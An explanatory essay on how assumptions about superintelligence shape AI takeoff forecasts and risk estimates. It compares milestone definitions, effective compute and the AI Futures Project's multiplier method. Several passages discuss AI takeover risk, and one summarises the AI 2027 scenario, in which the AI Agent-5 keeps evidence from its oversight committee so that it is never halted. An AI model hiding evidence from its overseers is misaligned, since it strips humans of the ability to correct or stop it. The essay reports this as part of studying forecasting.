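# How assumptions about the capability of superintelligence shape takeoff forecasts and risk estimates

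## What a takeoff forecast is and which assumptions it makes

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff forecast estimates how long this would take. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters model how AI research works, fill the gaps in the data with guesses, and calculate how long the modeled takeoff lasts. The results vary widely. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), some takeoffs finish within months, while others stall before reaching superintelligence until more computing power becomes available.

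### Timelines, takeoff and risk

A takeoff forecast gives a duration, counted from a milestone that the forecaster has to pick. People often confuse it with timeline forecasts and risk estimates. A timeline forecast gives the year in which AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming. A risk estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems.

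*AI 2027* combines all of these. It is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland (a competitive forecaster) and Romeo Dean, published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research, and has two endings: one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, though they later added a note that their medians had been somewhat later. The numbers are in separate supplements. The one on takeoff, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and gives a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, about a year later. The 80%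 interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, somewhat earlier than the median.

The group's dates have moved a great deal since. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. By April 2026, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had pulled his median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. (They were reacting to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic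 was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported, so outsiders mostly can't check it.)

A claim like "one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence" could be true whether the superhuman coder comes in 2027 or in 2035. In practice, though, dates and durations are correlated. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that takeoff tends to be faster in worlds where AGI is easier to develop. If the whole path to AGI is short, the last part of it can't be very long. Developers can also get through that part quickly, because their largest training runs still use only a small share of the world's chips and have room to grow. So someone who expects AGI early has a reason to lean towards a fast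 takeoff too.

A risk estimate needs premises beyond those of a takeoff forecast. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, gives his estimates of about 50% for superintelligence by 2029 and about 70% for a catastrophe such as human extinction if things go on as they are. Getting from the first figure to the second requires views about what the systems would aim for, whether people could control them, and what the systems could do if people failed, none of which a calculation about research speed can supply. Davidson acknowledges that his own framework can forecast when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world GDP, but not when AI becomes superhuman at deception or whether unaligned AI kills everyone.

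### The research loop

AI research is mostly a cycle in which researchers choose an experiment to test an idea, code and run it, and study the result to decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland sort this work into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running, monitoring). In their sketch of a typical month at a leading company, most of the computing power goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small run a week, plus many tiny ones to catch bugs. Ideas that do well get larger tests, and the best eventually go into the big run.

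Implementation is the easier part of research to automate, partly because it is simpler to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth doing. Suppose AI does the coding 100 times faster, which is roughly what Kokotajlo and Lifland mean by a superhuman coder. Research as a whole speeds up far less, because experiments still take as long to run and people still have to debate what the results mean. If coding used to take half of a project's time, the project now takes just over half as long, a speedup of about two. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a speedup of five, counting several other gains from faster coding.

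To go much beyond that, AI also has to get good at selection, a skill forecasters call research taste. Takeoff models depend heavily on it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines taste and software engineering, so METR treats its model as a forecast of when AI automates research and makes no claim about how fast AI progresses afterward.

Feedback is possible because the loop's product is also one of its inputs. A better AI system can immediately work on its successor, whereas a new drug can't do drug research. Weak versions of this feedback exist everywhere but have little effect. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of Google. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company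 saves 0.05% of its work time and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a speedup to cause explosive growth.

The calculation changes once AI can do the whole job. In its review of Davidson's report, the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a worked example that starts with 20,000 good researchers who double the quality of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI matches human researchers, the easy ideas are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But training such a system takes so much more computing power than running it that its developer could run 100 million copies. Those copies would complete the first doubling in about two weeks, though the example allows a month.

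That example assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without waiting for chips or for one another, which is very doubtful. It also covers only the first doubling. After that, the AI researchers are better, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. If the improvement in the researchers outweighs the added difficulty, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If the difficulty grows faster, the feedback loop speeds up research for a while, but the effect then fades. Davidson summarizes the balance between these two effects in a single number, the returns to software research.

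### Compute, software and effective compute

Forecasters need a common unit for progress that comes partly from chips and partly from ideas. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, and its unit for training is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them to train by Kokotajlo and colleagues' figure. Software efficiency is how far each operation goes. If algorithms from 2025 achieve with one operation what took ten in 2020, a training run in 2025 counts tenfold. The product is effective compute, which in Davidson's framework breaks down as

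effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in each makes effective compute grow very fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rounded pace would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Every factor is uncertain (the report also cites an estimate of 6 a year for algorithms), and investors may not be able to keep multiplying their spending by 2.5 each year.

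The split between the factors matters for takeoff because feedback reaches them at different speeds. A better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once, whereas a better chip needs a factory. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore hold training compute fixed and consider how far software alone could go, a process known as a software intelligence explosion. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, software accounts for a little under half of current growth, measured in orders of magnitude. A forecaster who holds hardware fixed therefore removes more than half of today's growth, and AI labour has to make up the difference before growth can exceed its current rate.

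Effective compute also measures only inputs. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more capable a system becomes with ten times as much of it. Capability might grow in proportion to effective compute. Or each equal gain in capability might require another tenfold increase, in which case exponential growth in effective compute would produce only linear growth in capability.

### Three intervals under one name

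The statistician I. J. Good gave the feedback argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument includes no estimate of how long the explosion would take, and it assumes a starting machine that already surpasses every human.

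Bostrom set the start lower. His takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence, and he distinguished slow takeoffs (decades or centuries) from moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). As *Superintelligence 6* summarises the chapter, he wrote the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to climb steeply after "crossover", the point from which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The guide's author wasn't convinced, and found the argument weakest in its claim that fast progress before crossover would either become explosive by itself or bring crossover soon. The argument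 also needs recalcitrance to stay roughly flat from crossover to superintelligence, which is a strong assumption because nobody has observed a system in that range.

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might get AI to 5%, and by 50% it may already have transformed the economy. He chose this period because he thinks the real disagreement is about the run-up to human-level AI.

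He then treats takeoff time as distance divided by speed. His best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, meaning that AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of an AI that can perform 20% of the tasks. Human investment alone would cover about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a takeoff of eight years. Letting AI do a growing share of the research cuts this to five. When he samples over his uncertainty about the inputs, the median falls to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

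Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins. Kokotajlo and Lifland's starts between those two starting points, with an AI that has one superhuman skill, and continues to superintelligence. Davidson's three years and their one year therefore cover different intervals, and Davidson guesses that the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a year. The labels for speed are also confusing. A one-year takeoff is "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, while Astral Codex Ten and others used to call the gradual, three-year kind that Davidson models "slow".

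The choice of interval changes the result even within one model. Davidson's simulation gives a median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% automation when he counts tasks in the general economy, and 4.3 years when he counts tasks in hardware and software research. AI research may well be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If so, AI is already doing most of that research by the time the economy reaches 20%, and the economic interval starts later, when progress is already fast.

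### Five choices

Anyone who puts a number on takeoff has made five separate choices, openly or not.

1. The starting milestone fixes when the clock starts, and how much AI is already contributing to research at that moment.
2. The level called superintelligence fixes when the clock stops, and a system that beats the best human expert is a much nearer target than one that outperforms large organisations.
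3. The growth path is the shape of the curve in between, above all whether each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.
4. The ceiling is the level at which capability or research speed stops rising, which the AI Futures Project's model places at "the limits of intelligence".
5. The power that cognitive ability gives in the world is how much a system of a given capability can actually get done, with the factories, laboratories, laws and human opponents it would find there.

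The assumption about how much power AI would have is the easiest one to make without noticing. Davidson's framework has no variable for persuasion, weapons or political control, yet he writes that by the end of his takeoff, AI very likely could permanently disempower all of humanity. He labels this as a belief, and he may be right, but it isn't a result of his simulation. The simulation ends with AI able to do all cognitive work, and concluding that such AI could gain power over everyone requires a further assumption about the world. Genewein and colleagues are more reserved. They write that even if progress continues far beyond human level, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would be omnipotent, or that it could certainly cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with nanobots.

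## How forecasts define the level of superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence as "far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks" is too vague to use in a forecast because it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how much better. Forecasters make it precise by comparing AI with individual people, large organisations or a mathematical ideal of intelligence. Forecasters who agree on how AI will progress can still put the arrival of superintelligence years apart if they use different comparisons.

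### The range of individual humans

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare AI with the staff of a leading AI company. They use four milestones:

- Superhuman coder (SC): with 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): the same speed and numbers, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments.
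- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): the same speed and numbers, plus a lead in skill over the best researcher that is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one at the company.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): roughly a SAR for every cognitive task, with a lead over the best human professional that is twice the best professional's lead over the median one. Here "best" and "median" refer to a whole field instead of one company.

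For these agents, "30 times as fast" refers to how long a task takes, excluding time spent waiting for experiments. Their expertise must also be varied enough to match top people with different specialities. Coding is part of a researcher's job, so the superhuman coder (SC) can't arrive after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but the two could arrive together if coding were the last skill that AI lacked. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that in 2027 their fictional company could run about 200,000 copies of a SAR, which they treat as equivalent to 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best humans.

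The SIAR is harder to picture, because it isn't obvious what twice a lead in skill means. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure leads as ratios, on a logarithmic scale:

log(AI ÷ best) = 2 × log(best ÷ median), so AI ÷ best = (best ÷ median)².

To estimate the ratio of best to median, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for research taste alone. They use the lower figure because skills other than engineering may limit progress once AI does all the research. Squaring 3.25 gives 10.6, which they round to 10. A SIAR therefore has about ten times the research taste of the best human, meaning it needs about a tenth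 of the experimental resources to make the same progress. It is about 34 times as good as the median researcher.

Much of that factor of ten comes from the choice to use ratios. If we measured leads by subtraction instead, and the median researcher scored 1 and the best scored 3.25, the best researcher's lead would be 2.25. An AI that led the best researcher by twice that amount would score 7.75, only 2.4 times the best researcher's score. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer ratios because they think ratios better fit the actual distribution of researchers' abilities.

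Only eight people answered the survey, all of them friends of the forecasters, and they were guessing about companies that have never existed. Squaring the answer magnifies any error in it. A SIAR is 4 times as good as the best human if the true ratio for taste is 2, and 25 times as good if it is 5. On the overall question, Kokotajlo and Lifland had themselves guessed 4 and the median answer was 6.25, which give 16 and 39 when squared. The survey also doesn't match the definition, which concerns skill alone and leaves out limits on computing power. The survey question was about the speed of a whole company's research, which depends on those limits. The factor of ten roughly indicates the level that Kokotajlo and Lifland have in mind, but it is too unreliable to treat as a measurement.

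The evidence is even thinner for ASI, because the survey covered only AI research and the definition extends to every cognitive task. The required lead also depends on how much people differ in ability. In a profession where the best people are only 1.2 times as good as the median, an AI 1.44 times as good as the best would qualify, but most people wouldn't call it "vastly better", which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's short description of ASI.

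In December 2025 the AI Futures Project revised these definitions for its new model. A SAR now only has to match the productivity of a project whose researchers are all as skilled as its best one. It no longer has to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous, so the same name now refers to an easier milestone. The SIAR's lead is now measured in standard deviations. The forecaster imagines drawing endless researchers from parallel Earths and works out how rare someone as good as the AI would be among them. Suppose the company's best researcher is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI then has to be 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level about one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach. Forecasters no longer need to choose a unit of skill, but they still have to guess how productive a one-in-10²⁰ researcher would be, because nobody can observe one.

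The new model also adds a milestone between research skill and superintelligence, called top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make that testable in principle, the AI Futures Project imagines giving the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, then asks whether it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to handle any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power. ASI does the same jobs with twice the best human's lead over the median professional. In this version, the "median professional" is an imaginary one, drawn from everyone who took the SAT (the American college admissions test) and then trained for the job, so that the bar doesn't depend on how selective each profession is.

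### Speed, numbers and quality

Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder (SC) and superhuman AI researcher (SAR) match the best humans in skill and are superhuman because they are fast and numerous. Only the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) also requires each copy to be much more skilled than any human. Bostrom had already distinguished speed, number and skill as ways of surpassing people in *Superintelligence*, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his three forms.

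A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, uses a typical human mind as the baseline, so this form doesn't require unusual brilliance. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. It is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts, and it improves when more members join or they organise themselves better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, give Bostrom's condition that it be at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

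The definition needs the words "in practice" because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work through any computer program by hand, including one that runs a superintelligence. In principle, that person could solve whatever the superintelligence solves, and quality would amount to enormous speed. Quality differs from speed only if the definition limits how long the humans have.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives a well-known definition that combines all three forms. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and spend hours, days or weeks on a task without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory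 equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Each genius in this country is only somewhat better than the best humans, and most of the country's advantage comes from speed and numbers. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his original definition word for word, but then asks readers to imagine 50 million people who are all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". That is a higher bar than being smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and people who refer to a "country of geniuses" could mean either level.

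### Large organisations

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparing the whole AI system with a group of people, because comparing one AI with one human is awkward when the AI can run as millions of copies. They use "AGI" for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This definition excludes systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's programs for playing Go and predicting protein shapes, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

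The standard set by a group of humans rises as their tools improve. If there were no limit on those tools, no AI could ever outperform humanity, since humans could build a superintelligence of their own and have it do the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare ASI with a fixed hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. By their definition, an ASI reliably outperforms this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

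They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if help from a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it because the bar could be much higher, since humans working with a strong AI may add something for a long time, and because people would still need to decide which results are useful.

The organisational bar sounds higher than Kokotajlo and Lifland's, but enough copies might reach it without any of them being smarter than a person. If Genewein and colleagues' group is 50,000 experts, they do 500,000 years of work over ten years, which an ASI has to beat in about one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's projected workforce of SARs, 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed, does 1.5 million years of work in a year. That is three times the human group's labour, with each agent only as skilled as the best human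 researcher. The comparison favours the AI because copies of one system may share the same blind spots, many experiments can't go 30 times faster, and these agents only have to be good at AI research. Still, a large enough workforce of TED-AIs could plausibly count as superintelligent for Genewein and colleagues while falling well short of ASI for the AI Futures Project.

### The theoretical limit

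Genewein and colleagues also describe the top end of the scale. They start from a measure of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It scores an agent on every task that a computer could in principle simulate, and gives simpler tasks more weight:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × expected reward on the task,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight.

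AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter devised, has by definition the highest possible score, meaning the highest weighted average reward across all tasks. A specialised program may well beat it on some of them. AIXI begins with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and favours the simpler ones. After each observation, it updates the hypotheses' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It therefore explores when information would be useful and stops when it has learned enough, without a separate rule for curiosity.

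AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. Real machines would stop improving sooner because they also face physical and computational limits.

AIXI therefore has a modest role in forecasting. It gives "more intelligent than any human organisation" a precise meaning and shows that the scale doesn't end near human level. Forecasters can't use it to place AGI or ASI on that scale, and Genewein and colleagues don't claim that they can. They describe their use of the score as non-literal and think exact thresholds matter less than a significant gap between the two levels. They also acknowledge the objection that the score, which averages performance across all computable worlds, may be a poor guide to how useful or influential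 a system would be in ours.

Arranged by what they compare AI with, from an ordinary person to the theoretical limit, the definitions look like this:

| Level | Comparison | Range of tasks | Speed and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Median human | Most cognitive tasks | No requirement |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | Typical human mind | Whatever that mind can do | Much faster |
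| SC (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Best coder at an AI company | Coding for AI research | 30 times the speed, 30 times as many |
| SAR (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Best researcher at an AI company | AI research | 30 times the speed, 30 times as many |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Enough copies for a tenth of US remote jobs |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Better than a Nobel laureate | Most relevant fields | 10–100 times the speed, millions of copies |
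| SIAR (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Lead over the best is twice the best's lead over the median | AI research | 30 times the speed, 30 times as many |
| ASI (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Same lead, measured across a whole field | Every cognitive task | 30 times the speed, 30 times as many |
| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | Beyond what humans can do in practice | Intellectual tasks generally | At least human speed |
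| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Any existing cognitive system | Many general domains | Many smaller intellects |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks | About a tenth of the time or less |
| AIXI (Genewein and colleagues) | Theoretical maximum | All computable tasks | Uncomputable |

The order is only approximate. A SIAR needs far more skill than a TED-AI, but only in one field, so AI could reach either level first.

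### One forecast, several dates

Because the word covers so many levels, two people can accept the same forecast and give different dates for superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians are July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. Of two people who accept these medians, one who counts an automated researcher that outperforms every human as superintelligent would say July 2027, while one who requires a large lead at every cognitive task would say April 2028.

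The gap is much larger in the slow scenarios. The 80% interval ends in March 2028 for the SAR, in 2034 for the SIAR, and after 2100 for ASI. A higher bar therefore delays the median by months but the end of the interval by decades, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes many cases in which progress slows sharply somewhere above the level of the best humans. In such a case, superintelligence could already have arrived by one definition and not be expected until the end of the century by another.

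Survey results also depend on definitions. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. Anyone who expects machines to be better at every task by 2047 should presumably expect them to be able to do every job soon afterwards. The 69-year gap probably reflects how the questions were worded more than a belief that the two events will be far apart.

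A demanding definition of superintelligence also excludes some potentially dangerous systems. Amodei writes that powerful AI is the level at which he starts to have "civilizational concerns", and he thinks a country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. If he is right, the danger begins with systems somewhat better than Nobel laureates in most fields, which needn't meet Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of ASI. A forecast that ASI is unlikely before 2040 would then be compatible with an AI takeover in 2030.

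*AI 2027* describes an AI called Agent-5 in November 2027, in a passage quoted in *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' blog analysis of the scenario. At AI research, each copy of Agent-5 is twice as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a typical scientist at a leading laboratory, which makes it a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). It is also better at corporate politics than any group of humans, and it ensures that the committee overseeing it never sees evidence that would lead to a halt. By the time the scenario reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) a month later, the humans have already lost much of their ability to intervene.

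### Uneven ability

All of these definitions put AI on a scale from less to more capable, but real systems don't fit neatly on one. Second Thoughts gives the example of radiology, where AI models have long outperformed the average radiologist on a range of image analysis tasks but aren't ready to do a radiologist's job. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it reaches the human median on most. If abilities are this uneven, a single level could describe systems with very different strengths. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* considers the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument to be how little attention he gave to what intelligence is.

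AI systems are better at some tasks than others, so if ASI has to be much better than humans at every cognitive task, its weakest skill determines when it arrives. A system could transform AI research and still not qualify because it is poor at interpreting images. Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement over the best humans. Second Thoughts notes that people have argued this about messy tasks such as forecasting, in contrast to chess, where computers are much better than grandmasters. If even one task is like this, an AI could never be twice as far ahead of the best human at it, and ASI would be impossible under a strict reading of the definition. The AI Futures Project's newer wording, "virtually all" tasks and 95% of remote jobs, avoids this problem by allowing some exceptions.

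Lifland replies that the gaps will narrow as AI improves. According to Second Thoughts, he argues that large software projects require fuzzy judgement, such as choosing an approach or noticing that it isn't working, and that an AI that learns this judgement to program well should be able to use it elsewhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that extending superhuman ability from AI research to every other cognitive task takes only about half as much improvement as going from a SAR to a SIAR, because many of the skills would transfer.

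That number is a guess and may be too low. Some skills may require experience outside the laboratory. Second Thoughts describes how Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, rented a parking lot in San Francisco for its idle cars, which then began honking at one another in the middle of the night. The developers seem not to have foreseen this, and the problem was discovered only because the cars were in use. An AI that has to become an excellent manager or biologist within months would have little time for such discoveries. If judgement learned from coding doesn't transfer well, takeoff slows down, both because AI research itself needs a wide range of skills and because developers would then have to work on each of the other fields.

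Another reply is that a system can have a single score even if its abilities are uneven. The Legg-Hutter measure adds up performance over all tasks, so a system that is excellent at some and poor at others still has a definite score. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems and their progress may be uneven in this way. But the reply only shows that a scale exists. Two systems with equal scores could differ in whether they can design a virus or run a company, and most people want to know about those differences.

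The AI Futures Project partly avoids the problem of uneven capabilities by using separate milestones for coding, AI research and general cognitive work. This works best for the early part of takeoff, where the model depends only on how good AI is at AI research. Weaknesses in other areas matter less at this stage, since an AI that writes bad novels can still improve algorithms. The later milestones depend on converting research skill into general ability, and the AI Futures Project describes its conversion as very rough. Its dates for TED-AI and ASI therefore deserve less confidence than its dates for automated research, even if its assumptions about research are all right.

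## How forecasts calculate the path from human-level research to superintelligence

To forecast the time between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need to get from one to the next without help from AI, then divide by how many times faster the research would go with AI doing it. Most of the disagreement about fast takeoffs is over these two numbers, and above all over whether research can keep getting faster with a fixed number of chips.

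### Years of human work divided by a speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the "human-only time" between levels of AI capability, which is how long a company's human researchers would take to get from one level to the next by improving the software, without using the AI for research or adding staff or chips. They guess that getting from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take four years, unless the SC is already a SAR, which they think has a 15% chance. Their median human-only time is 19 years from the SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 95 years from the SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

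The speedup, called the AI R&D progress multiplier, is how many times faster AI software improves when AI does research than when humans work alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the multiplier at 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

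Dividing the human-only years by the AI multiplier only works if both numbers describe the same stage of research. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that they do. The multiplier compares AI with humans who face the same remaining ideas, so the human-only years already include the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The group's original timelines model did not account for this effect. It assumed that an AI that doubles research speed would make progress twice as fast as in earlier years, even though the easy ideas had since been found, and this made its dates too early.

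The multiplier also rises during each step, because better AI arrives along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so halfway through the work between the SAR and the SIAR the multiplier is about 79 (the square root of 25 × 250). If H is the human-only time, m the starting multiplier and k the ratio of the final multiplier to the starting one, then

calendar time = (H ÷ m) × (1 − 1/k) ÷ ln k.

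The first factor is how long the step would take at its starting speed, and the rest is the saving from speeding up on the way. From the SAR to the SIAR, 19 ÷ 25 is 0.76 years. With k = 10 the saving factor is 0.39, which gives 0.30 years, or three and a half months. From the SIAR to ASI, 95 ÷ 250 is 0.38 years and k is 8, which gives 0.16 years, or two months. Both match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland got by simulation. (They match only if the multiplier rises with the amount of work done. If it rose steadily with the calendar instead, the step from SAR to SIAR would take 0.19 years.)

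| Step | Human-only years, median (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar time, median | Arrival, 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), or 0 with 15% probability | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | May 2027 to 2034 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | June 2027 to after 2100 |

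The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about thirteen. The total is longer because any step can take decades more than its median but only a few months less.

### Where the human-only years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the four years from SC to SAR by considering several cases. They give a 25% chance that the SC lacks only skills that new training environments could teach without extra computing power, which would take human engineers about two years. They give 30% to the case where that training needs much more computing power, so researchers must first make the algorithms more efficient, and another 30% to the case where researchers must solve a scientific problem, such as how to learn from far less data. They guess that each of these two cases would take about five years. They argue that the scientific problem would take years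 rather than decades, mainly because game-playing AI advanced in the last decade from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a much more data-efficient successor.

They calculate the 19 years from a guess. They assume that about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, has gone into AI by the time it matches the company's median researcher, and that humans would need five more years to raise it to the level of the best one. Cumulative research therefore grows from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. The SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so cumulative research has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 to almost 34 years, an increase of about 19 years.

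That guess of five years has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, which the calculation widens considerably. The step to the SIAR takes 2.3 human-only years if the guess is replaced with 1 year, and 394 if it is replaced with 25. These results almost exactly match the ends of the published interval for the step, so nearly all of the uncertainty about it comes from uncertainty about how much research separates an AI as good as a median researcher from one as good as the best.

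For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume another one and a half jumps of the same size. The central values give about 80 years, and the simulation gives a median of 95. The interval extends to a million years because large jumps compound. They think a million years is probably too high, but they can't rule out that progress would almost stop without new chips. Nobody has experience of a company that owns a superhuman AI but does its research using only humans, and Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is the difficulty of knowing how to ask anyone about human-only years.

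### Where the multipliers come from

For the superhuman coder (SC), Kokotajlo and Lifland list how fast, cheap coding would help. A company could temporarily put all its chips behind its most important project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They reduce the total slightly because copies of one AI share blind spots, which gives a product of 5.8, and they settle on 5.

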